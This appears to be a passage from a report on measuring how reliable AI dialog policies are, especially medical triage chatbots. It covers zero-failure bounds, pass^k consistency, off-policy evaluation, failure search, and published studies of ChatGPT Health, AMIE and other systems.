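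The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble those in real use. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air's success rate on retail tasks in a customer-service benchmark rose from 57.0 to 80.7 percent when only the model playing the customer changed. Thousands of conversations with each simulated customer would have made both figures precise, but they would still have differed by over 20 points.

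Finally, a person or program has to recognize the failures. Li and colleagues checked the final state of the company's database after each run. In 67 percent of the failed runs, the model had made a change, finished normally and received no error message at the end. A grader that passed every such run would catch only about a third of the failures, so the bound after a test with no detected failures would be roughly 9/n instead of 3/n.

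Graders can also count successes as failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the τ-bench benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. With so many errors, even a perfect policy could not pass a test for a 1 percent failure rate.

### When the limit is one in a million or less

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such software would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so the expected wait for a first failure when testing one copy is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

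Fixing faults as they turn up does not shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell with each repair. The program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Adding a separate checker does not remove the need for long tests either, because the checker may miss the same emergencies as the policy. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers would have to run the policy and checker together on 30,000 emergencies to show that the pair misses fewer than 0.01 percent of emergencies. They could not just test each on 300 and multiply the two 1 percent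 limits.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who starts out knowing nothing should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

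Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A policy that has completed 3,000 conversations without a failure thus has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one, and about a 91 percent chance of completing the next 300. A service with 50,000 conversations a day would reach 3,000 in about an hour and a half.

An observer who starts with other evidence, such as the developer's record, could be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might expect. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer again started out ignorant, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or 86 percent.

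These arguments apply less strictly to conversations than to aircraft. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in normal use. A chatbot that talks to simulated patients fits that description. If a simulated conversation costs 10 cents, the 3 million needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would cost $300,000. But if a clinician had to check each one for five minutes, that would take 250,000 hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective by Littlewood and Strigini, made the same point about software in general. Cheap computing had made long simulated tests feasible, so the question was now whether the test setup and the program that judged the results could be trusted.

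They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, although others often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For triage, showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent seems feasible if testers have realistic cases and a good grader. Showing a rate below one in a million would require a simulator and a grader that are almost never wrong, and nobody has shown that a simulated patient is that accurate.

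### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures of repeated success can make the same policy look excellent or useless. One, written pass@k, is the probability of succeeding at least once in k runs. The other, written pass^k, is the probability of succeeding in all k. If each run succeeds with probability p, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Reliability is the chance that a policy succeeds in a single run. A policy with a reliability of 20 percent has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 runs, and about a 4 in a billion chance of succeeding in all 12.

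Evaluators estimate both measures from a fixed number of runs per task. For a task with c successes in n runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, pass@2 is 1 − 1/45, or 98 percent, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62 percent. The formulas assume that one run does not affect the next, so testers must reset the system each time.

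Evaluators then average over tasks, and the average depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two policies both succeed in half of all runs. The first always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 50 percent for any k. The second has a 50 percent chance of success on every task, so its pass@12 is 99.98 percent and its pass^12 is 0.02 percent.

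The measure of success in every run comes from τ-bench in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61 percent of that benchmark's retail tasks in a single run, but only 25 percent in all of eight. The results of Li and colleagues show how much newer models differ:

| Model | Success in one run | At least once in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
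| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate in a single run, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent across runs. It succeeded every time on 231 tasks, never on 147 and sometimes on the remaining 129. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on 68, never on 31 and sometimes on 408. GPT-6 Astra would be easier to use safely, because a company could find most of the tasks it can't do and give them to people. Kimi-K3 might be the better starting point for further training, since it can already do nearly every task at least some of the time.

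Even 20 successes out of 20 are weak evidence that a model is reliable at a single task. The model could still fail at that task up to 14 percent of the time, according to the exact zero-failure bound.

Other benchmarks from 2026 show similar drops, though their tasks are mostly not conversations. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate was 69 percent for a single run and 44 percent when all eight runs had to succeed. Kimi K3's rate fell from 29 percent to zero, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from slightly below 29 percent to 18 percent. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model fully completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none of them every time. A Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 every time. With only 25 tasks, the 95 percent interval for the share it completed every time is about 9 to 45 percent, so the benchmark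 gives only a rough idea of how consistent that model is.

Making a model always pick its most probable word does not fully remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever a model allowed it and ran every task five times. Models that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently, because of small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic. The study's measure of overall reliability also covers robustness and predictability. Across 15 models released over 24 months, it improved moderately on customer-service conversations and hardly at all on general research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

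Many published scores contain no information about consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that papers too often report a success rate from a single run per task and rarely say how many runs they used.

### Reusing recorded conversations

A hospital that already runs one policy has thousands of recorded conversations and may want to use them to estimate how a new policy would have performed, without trying it on patients. This is called off-policy evaluation.

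The classic method is importance weighting. It counts a recorded conversation more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. If π_old held the conversations and π_new is the policy under evaluation, the weight of conversation i is

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

and the estimated return of the new policy is the average of wᵢRᵢ over the recorded conversations, where Rᵢ is the return of conversation i. The patient's replies also affect how likely a conversation is, but they depend only on what the patient has heard, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio. Nobody needs a model of the patient.

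Suppose the old policy asked half of its patients whether the pain spread. Of 100 recorded conversations, 50 included the question and 45 of those succeeded. Of the 50 without it, 30 succeeded. The new policy asks 80 percent of patients and is otherwise identical. Each conversation with the question gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one without it gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's estimated success rate is (1.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 30)/100, or 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for the old policy.

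Importance sampling works well for one decision, but the ratios multiply over a conversation. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a 20-turn conversation gets a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If every ratio is 0.8, the weight is about 0.01. The estimate can then depend on a few conversations with very large weights.

The more the two policies differ, the less information the old records give about the new one. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions on every turn, and the new one chooses them 60 and 40 percent of the time. The ratios of new to old probability are then 1.2 and 0.8. Over 20 turns, a conversation's weight can reach 38, but few come close, and 1,000 records give about as much information as 460 conversations with the new policy. If the new policy instead chooses the actions 90 and 10 percent of the time, the ratios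 are 1.8 and 0.2, and it takes about 20,000 records to match one new conversation.

This problem is worse for language models, because the weight multiplies the ratios for every token. With 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a weight of about 21,000. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a similar instability in training, where highly variable ratios can ruin a multi-turn policy.

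Weighting also can't make up for data missing from the records. If the old policy never referred anyone with jaw pain, no recorded conversation shows what happens when a policy does. If the records contain five emergencies, weighting can't make them provide as much evidence as 300 would.

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) avoids multiplying the ratios. Its method, ENIGMA, trains a language model to read a conversation and estimate directly how much more common it would be under the new policy than in the records. The researchers trained 24 agents to sell airline tickets by imitating human sellers. Twenty people playing customers each held five conversations with every agent, giving 100 scored conversations per agent. ENIGMA predicted each agent's average score from the conversations of the other 23.

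The predictions' correlation with the human scores averaged 0.96, compared with 0.73 for a method that had each agent talk to a simulated customer. Among the better agents, where the differences were smaller, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37.

These good results depended on having records from similar agents. Jiang and colleagues did not use conversations between humans as records, because human sellers nearly always booked the ticket and so made few of the agents' mistakes. In a second experiment, on casual conversation, excluding the most similar agents lowered the average correlation from 0.97 to 0.65. A high correlation also shows only that the method ranks agents well, not that it could distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent.

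Researchers have attempted less with real users. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had 280 rated replies from seven students. They evaluated only two choices on each turn, which tool to use and how detailed to be, and capped the weights at 50. They made no claim about the value of whole conversations. Always using a tool had the highest estimated value on average, but it appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. With seven users, this is only a hint, but it is another case where the average doesn't show harm to a group.

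Newer methods for language models do not use these ratios. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that does not need the probabilities of the recorded replies. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on the records and uses it to simulate conversations with the new policy. Simulation avoids the exploding weights, but the estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is.

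### Searching for failures

Most cases in random testing are ordinary ones, which a good policy handles well. A tester can instead look for failures on purpose, for example by starting from a case the policy nearly got wrong and changing the patient's age, the wording or the order of the symptoms until the policy fails.

When failures are very rare, such a search has little to guide it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used weaker versions of the same policy, which fail more often, to train a second model to predict which situations cause failures. They then tested the final policy in the situations this model rated most dangerous. In simulated driving and in the control of a simulated human body, this found failures many times faster than random testing.

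Perez and colleagues (2022) later applied the idea to language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they had one model write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The adversarial patients in Google's ResidencyRL experiment had a similar purpose, but their difficult behavior was part of the case design.

A search for failures can reveal a dangerous fault that 3,000 random conversations would probably miss, and developers can then fix it or write a rule for it. But the share of failures in a search doesn't measure how often the system would fail in ordinary use. ResidencyRL's error rates with adversarial patients, for example, don't show how often it would make the same errors in a clinic.

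To convert the failure rate in a search into the failure rate in real use, testers need to know how common each situation is in real use. Suppose half of a 3,000-conversation search involves a kind of patient who makes up 1 in 10,000 real users, and the policy fails in 40 of those 1,500 conversations. That is a failure rate of about 2.7 percent with such patients, which adds about 0.00027 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or one failure in 375,000 conversations. This correction is importance weighting again, but applied only to the starting situation, so there is no long product of probability ratios. Uesato and colleagues could make it because they knew how often each situation occurred in their simulators, but nobody has such frequencies for the ways real patients describe chest pain.

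A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. The zero-failure bound does not apply, because the cases are not a random sample. Littlewood and Strigini judged in 1993 that stress testing of software was more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability. The same is true of searching for failures in a dialog policy, so a developer needs both a search to find failures and a random sample to estimate how often they occur.

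### Retraining and updates

All of these tests measure one trained policy. Retraining with the same data and method but different random choices produces a different policy, which may fail with different patients. In the comparison of PCQC and ATPO, for example, accuracy on one set of cases had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between training runs of the same method. By the same bound as before, if three training runs all produce an acceptable policy, up to 63 percent of future runs could still produce an unacceptable one. A paper therefore needs many training runs to support recommending a method, and a hospital has to thoroughly test the exact policy it will use.

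Developers who train several policies and keep the best one also need to test that one on new conversations. Suppose they train ten policies that all fail in 1 percent of conversations, and test each on 100. Each policy has a 37 percent chance of passing without a failure, so about four of them will, but whichever one the developers keep will still fail in 1 percent of conversations.

An update raises the same problem for a policy already in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. An update to a language model can change any reply, so the count of failure-free conversations starts again from zero. If a service updates its model every month, showing that its failure rate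 stays below 0.1 percent takes about 36,000 failure-free conversations a year.

Testers can save some of the clinicians' time by running the old and new versions on the same patients and reviewing only the cases in which the final decisions differ. If the old version's failure rate is below 0.1 percent and the two versions make the same final decision for each of 3,000 new patients, the new version's failure rate is below about 0.2 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence. Each test needs new patients, because developers who keep reusing a test set will gradually fit the policy to it.

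Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the policy has not changed, because the world around it changes. A hospital may close a clinic that the policy refers patients to, or a new drug may come into common use. A company that rents its language model may also not know when the model has changed, in which case it has to test on a schedule.

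## What tests with simulated and real patients have found

Most of the evidence on medical chatbots comes from general-purpose language models rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning on medical consultations. Researchers trained ResidencyRL and the ATPO and PCQC policies that way and tested them with simulated patients. The mental-health chatbot Ash was tested with real users, but the test did not measure whether it missed emergencies. Tests of general-purpose chatbots are only indirect evidence about specially trained policies, but they include a large randomized experiment and a trial in a working clinic.

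### Early and final diagnosis

In the simplest tests, researchers give a model a written case and ask what it would do. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from a medical reference work. The models received the information about each case in stages, and had to list the diseases that could explain the symptoms, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan the treatment. They worked through every case three times, and medical students scored the answers.

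The models usually got the final diagnosis right once the case included the test results. They did worst at the first stage, where they often failed more than 80 percent of the questions.

That figure partly reflects strict scoring, because an answer failed if it left out one correct disease or included one wrong one. A model that judges each of ten diseases correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰). The models' overall accuracy, a more lenient measure, was between 81 and 90 percent. Even on that measure, they scored about 21 percentage points lower on listing possible diseases than on the final diagnosis.

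In a conversation, the early list matters because it determines the next question. A policy that leaves a heart attack off the list is less likely to ask the man with the tight chest whether his pain spreads. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early. However, the researchers switched off optional reasoning settings, so the models may do better in ordinary use. The cases are also public, and models that had seen them in training would do better on them than on new patients.

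### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service's recommendations on how soon a patient needs care, a decision that a policy has no later chance to correct. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. At the time of the test, it ran on GPT-5-mini with reasoning.

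The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses. In each one, the chatbot had to choose whether the patient should monitor the symptoms at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

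Three physicians decided which levels of urgency were acceptable for each patient. When only one level was acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose it for 93 percent of patients who could wait weeks, 77 percent of those who needed a doctor within two days, 48 percent of those with an emergency, and 35 percent of those who could stay at home. It told the other 33 of the 64 emergency patients (52 percent) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

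Those 64 responses cover only two medical problems. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it under-triaged in none of 128 responses. Combining all six problems lowers the under-triage rate from 52 percent (33 of 64) to 17 percent (33 of 192). Both mixes of problems are arbitrary, so neither rate estimates how often the service would miss emergencies among its users.

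*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, by contrast, reports that six language models reached an accuracy of 89 percent on 50 cases. The models generally recognized the emergencies. They more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a system that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

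ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest how it went wrong. In one reply, it recognized the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then played it down and pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences. All five errors on ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results, some of which the chatbot called reassuring. Four of the five involved a Black patient and one a white patient. With only eight responses in each group, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Race had no significant effect in the study as a whole, but the data are too sparse to rule out an important effect.

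In cases where two neighboring levels were acceptable, a friend's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, although nearly all of the new recommendations were still acceptable.

### Suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner that links to a crisis hotline. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message contained only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, although those results did not make him any safer.

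Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without such findings. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Fourteen versions are too few to establish that this pattern holds generally, but the case of the 27-year-old shows that irrelevant information can suppress the banner.

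The banner is separate from the reply, in which the chatbot still told the man to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Like an action mask, the banner helps only if the system detects when it is needed.

### OpenAI's objection

According to Digital Health Insights, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect the intended use of ChatGPT Health, in which people add information over several turns. The researchers pointed out that their cases were clear and standardized. Real users often leave out information. Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that OpenAI had said the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment." But OpenAI also presented it as a way to recommend how urgently someone should follow up with a clinician, which is what the study tested.

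Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the test's format affected the results. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the 60 original cases, without the 16 variations, to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reworded some messages to sound more like a patient and let the models answer some freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to one of the four levels.

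| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but measured under-triage of emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. All the free answers counted as under-triage were classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A typical one told the patient with signs of ketoacidosis to be seen that day, test for ketones immediately, and go to the emergency department if the result was high or no test was available. A physician who reviewed two of these answers judged them safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

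Free-text answers do not always score worse than multiple-choice answers. In a smaller experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in every run with both formats.

The 52 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to users. But the free answers may still be unsafe, because across all cases 60 percent of them made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. If the patient can't do the check or misjudges the result, good advice can still lead to a bad decision. A single-message test can't measure how often that happens.

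### When patients ask follow-up questions

In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five general chatbots on questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients. They gave each chatbot the patients' messages from 238 threads, one at a time. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0 if wrong, 50 if partly right and 100 if fully right. The table shows the average scores.

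| Model | First question | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 |

All five models got worse. Munnangi and Savage report that the share of wrong replies roughly tripled by the second follow-up. GPT-5, the best of the five, gave a fully correct reply to 41.2 percent of all messages. In 16.8 percent of threads, it gave both a fully correct reply and a completely wrong one.

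One possible cause of the decline is that early mistakes lead to later ones, as in imitation learning. Munnangi and Savage tested this by replacing each model's earlier replies with the physician's. If the mistakes had been the main cause, the scores should have recovered. Claude Haiku's score on the second follow-up rose from 47.3 to 50.8, but GPT-5's fell from 59.0 to 50.0. The decline therefore seems to occur mainly because the later messages are harder to answer, or because the physicians' replies to them are harder to match. Some patients write little more than a thank-you, and the physician adds a warning in reply, which the grader then checks for in the model's reply.

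Wrong replies also tended to follow other wrong replies. GPT-5's replies were wrong 38.6 percent of the time when its previous reply was wrong, and 6.3 percent of the time when its previous reply was fully correct. This could happen even if no error caused another. Suppose a fifth of the threads are hard, and a model gets 40 percent of its replies wrong in those and 5 percent in the others. If the errors within each thread are independent, a wrong reply will follow 28 percent of wrong replies and 10 percent of right ones, because a thread with a wrong reply is more likely to be hard.

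The patients' messages were fixed, so nobody answered the models' questions. The test can show whether a chatbot gives good replies later in a conversation, but not whether it asks good questions.

### A framework that scores more than urgency

Testing how well a system questions patients requires a real or simulated patient to answer. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, used simulated patients in SAFE-Triage, a framework that also scores communication with the patient and the summary for the clinician. It combines human ratings, automatic text measures, a language model acting as judge, and repeated runs of dangerous or rare conditions.

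The study compared two tools, neither of which had been trained on consultations by reinforcement learning. One was GPT-5.2 with written instructions. In the other, a statistical model set the urgency and selected most of the yes-or-no questions, while a language model handled the wording and wrote the diagnosis. Both tools were tested in conversations on 40 cases based on hospital records. In a separate test without conversations, they rated how urgently 10,030 patients needed care from the patients' records.

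| Measure | GPT-5.2 with instructions | Structured tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency level, 10,030 records | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triage of patients at the most urgent level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Runs of one case that gave its most common urgency level | 85% | 100% |
| Clinicians' rating of whether it asked enough, out of 6 | 5.18 | 4.08 |

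The structured tool was easy to inspect and gave the same urgency level every time, but it was wrong more often than GPT-5.2 with instructions. It also made larger errors with the most urgent patients, rating 45.1 percent of them at least two levels too low, compared with 1.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

It is not a fair test of structured tools in general, though. If the records didn't mention a symptom, the simulated patient told the structured tool that it was absent, but could tell GPT-5.2 that the answer was unknown. The two tools also used different language models for some of the work. Nurses who could see the patients and measure their vital signs had set the urgency levels that the tools had to match, which may explain why both tools missed so many patients at the most urgent level. All 10,030 patients ended up in the hospital, so the test can't show whether either tool recognizes people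 who could safely stay at home.

Clinicians gave both tools high marks for clarity and lower ones for diagnosis, recommendations and asking enough questions. The language-model judge's scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians' scores, at about 0.19 on average across the measures. Developers who use such a judge's scores as a reward should therefore check them against clinicians' scores first.

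### When people hold the conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of a medical problem and imagined that they had it. They then decided what care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The ten scenarios included a bleed around the brain, pneumonia and a common cold.

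Three groups each used a general chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose care no better than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group would have.

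The conversations show that information was lost in two places:

| Who had to name a relevant condition | How often they did |
|---|---|
| Model with the full written scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The first loss was partly due to participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information that a nurse would have asked for, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also misunderstood some messages, and two dropped or diluted a correct answer when the user added details. Two participants described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one chatbot reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

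The second loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, it suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from its suggestions. Advice that leaves the last step to the patient, like many of the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, depends on this ability.

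These models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. A newer model might ask more questions and state its advice more clearly. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the full scenario. The participants were healthy people who read about symptoms. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or less well if they panicked.

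### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. It received the scenario, exchanged messages with one of the three chatbots and answered the same questions. These simulated users did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of 300 conversations and choosing the right care in 57.3 percent.

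The simulator did not reliably show which scenarios were difficult, so testers could not correct its overestimates of success by subtracting a fixed amount. Among GPT-4o users, when simulated users chose the right care 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real users' success. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per chatbot, but they do not support using such a simulator instead of people.

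The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Ten people with the same illness would describe it differently and draw different conclusions from the reply. A language model given the scenario probably reports the symptoms more completely than a person would and interprets another language model's answer better.

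The simulated patients in SAFE-Triage had a similar flaw. When they talked to GPT-5.2, they expressed uncertainty in only 0.8 percent of their answers, whereas real patients often don't know when a symptom began or what their pills are called.

This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy can only learn to deal with behavior it encounters in training. ResidencyRL's simulated patients withhold some facts until the policy asks for them, so the policy gets practice with the first kind of loss that Bean and colleagues observed. But the policy is scored on the diagnosis and plan it submits, not on what a person would do after reading its advice. To train for the second kind of loss, developers would need simulated patients who misunderstand advice as often as real people do, and in the same ways.

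Actors playing patients can also differ from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), real patients tended to rate a chatbot lower than actors had rated earlier versions. The difference was clearest for trust. Fewer than half of the real patients felt the system was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Physicians who read the conversations gave higher ratings than they had in the earlier simulations, though the model was also newer.

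### A Boston clinic with physicians watching

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent-care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It took their history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

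AMIE used Gemini 2.5, a general model, without additional medical training, so it was not a policy trained on consultations. Its designers divided the conversation into five phases with separate instructions: opening, history-taking, checking possible diagnoses, presenting them, and closing. AMIE also kept a running record of the patient's details, the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. After 50 chats, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow, so this small study tested two versions of the system.

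A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat seriously upset the patient, if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. One hundred patients finished their chats, and the analysis included the 98 who went on to attend their appointments.

For 90 percent of the 98 patients, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the one that physicians settled on after reviewing the patient's chart eight weeks later. Its first suggestion was right for 56 percent. Reviewers who did not know whose work they were rating found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of their lists of diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage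 of being able to examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

### What zero safety stops can show

No physician stopped a chat. By the zero-failure bound, 100 chats without a stop give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of such chats would need one. That bound is reassuring for a first trial, but a 3 percent rate would be far too high for a large service, since 50,000 conversations a day would mean 1,500 stops.

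The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental-health complaints. Participants had to speak English and own a computer, and they knew that a physician was watching. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, so the study provides no estimate of how often it would miss an emergency. Despite the screening, two patients raised a concern related to pregnancy or mental health during the chat, although their charts gave another reason for the visit, and such patients would regularly use a public service.

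Although no conversation was stopped, physicians made a remark to the patient on three occasions. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected a mistake by AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come.

The first two remarks concern the most important part of triage. In the first case, AMIE's questions had not satisfied the physician that the patient was safe. Another patient with the same answers might have had the emergency, so the lack of harm doesn't show that AMIE handled the conversation well. If a hospital counts all three remarks as failures, the observed rate is about 3 percent, and the true rate could be nearly 8 percent. If it counts only the two about emergencies, the observed rate is about 2 percent, and the true rate could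 be as high as around 6 percent.

The setup may also have made physicians less likely to stop a chat, because they spoke to every patient right afterward and could correct mistakes then. Patients who received wrong information had it for only a few minutes before that conversation. The result applies to AMIE used together with a physician and does not show that AMIE alone would be equally safe.

### How physicians can oversee a chatbot

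Watching every chat takes at least as much of a physician's time as the chat itself. Brodeur and colleagues describe what other developers have done instead. At Alan Health, a physician has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That catches many mistakes, but a patient with chest pain may act on a bad reply before the physician reads it. Hippocratic AI limits its systems to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis, and the systems can pass a patient to a nurse. Babylon Health's older symptom checker, which did not use a language model, operated without such supervision, and critics worried that it would misdiagnose people.

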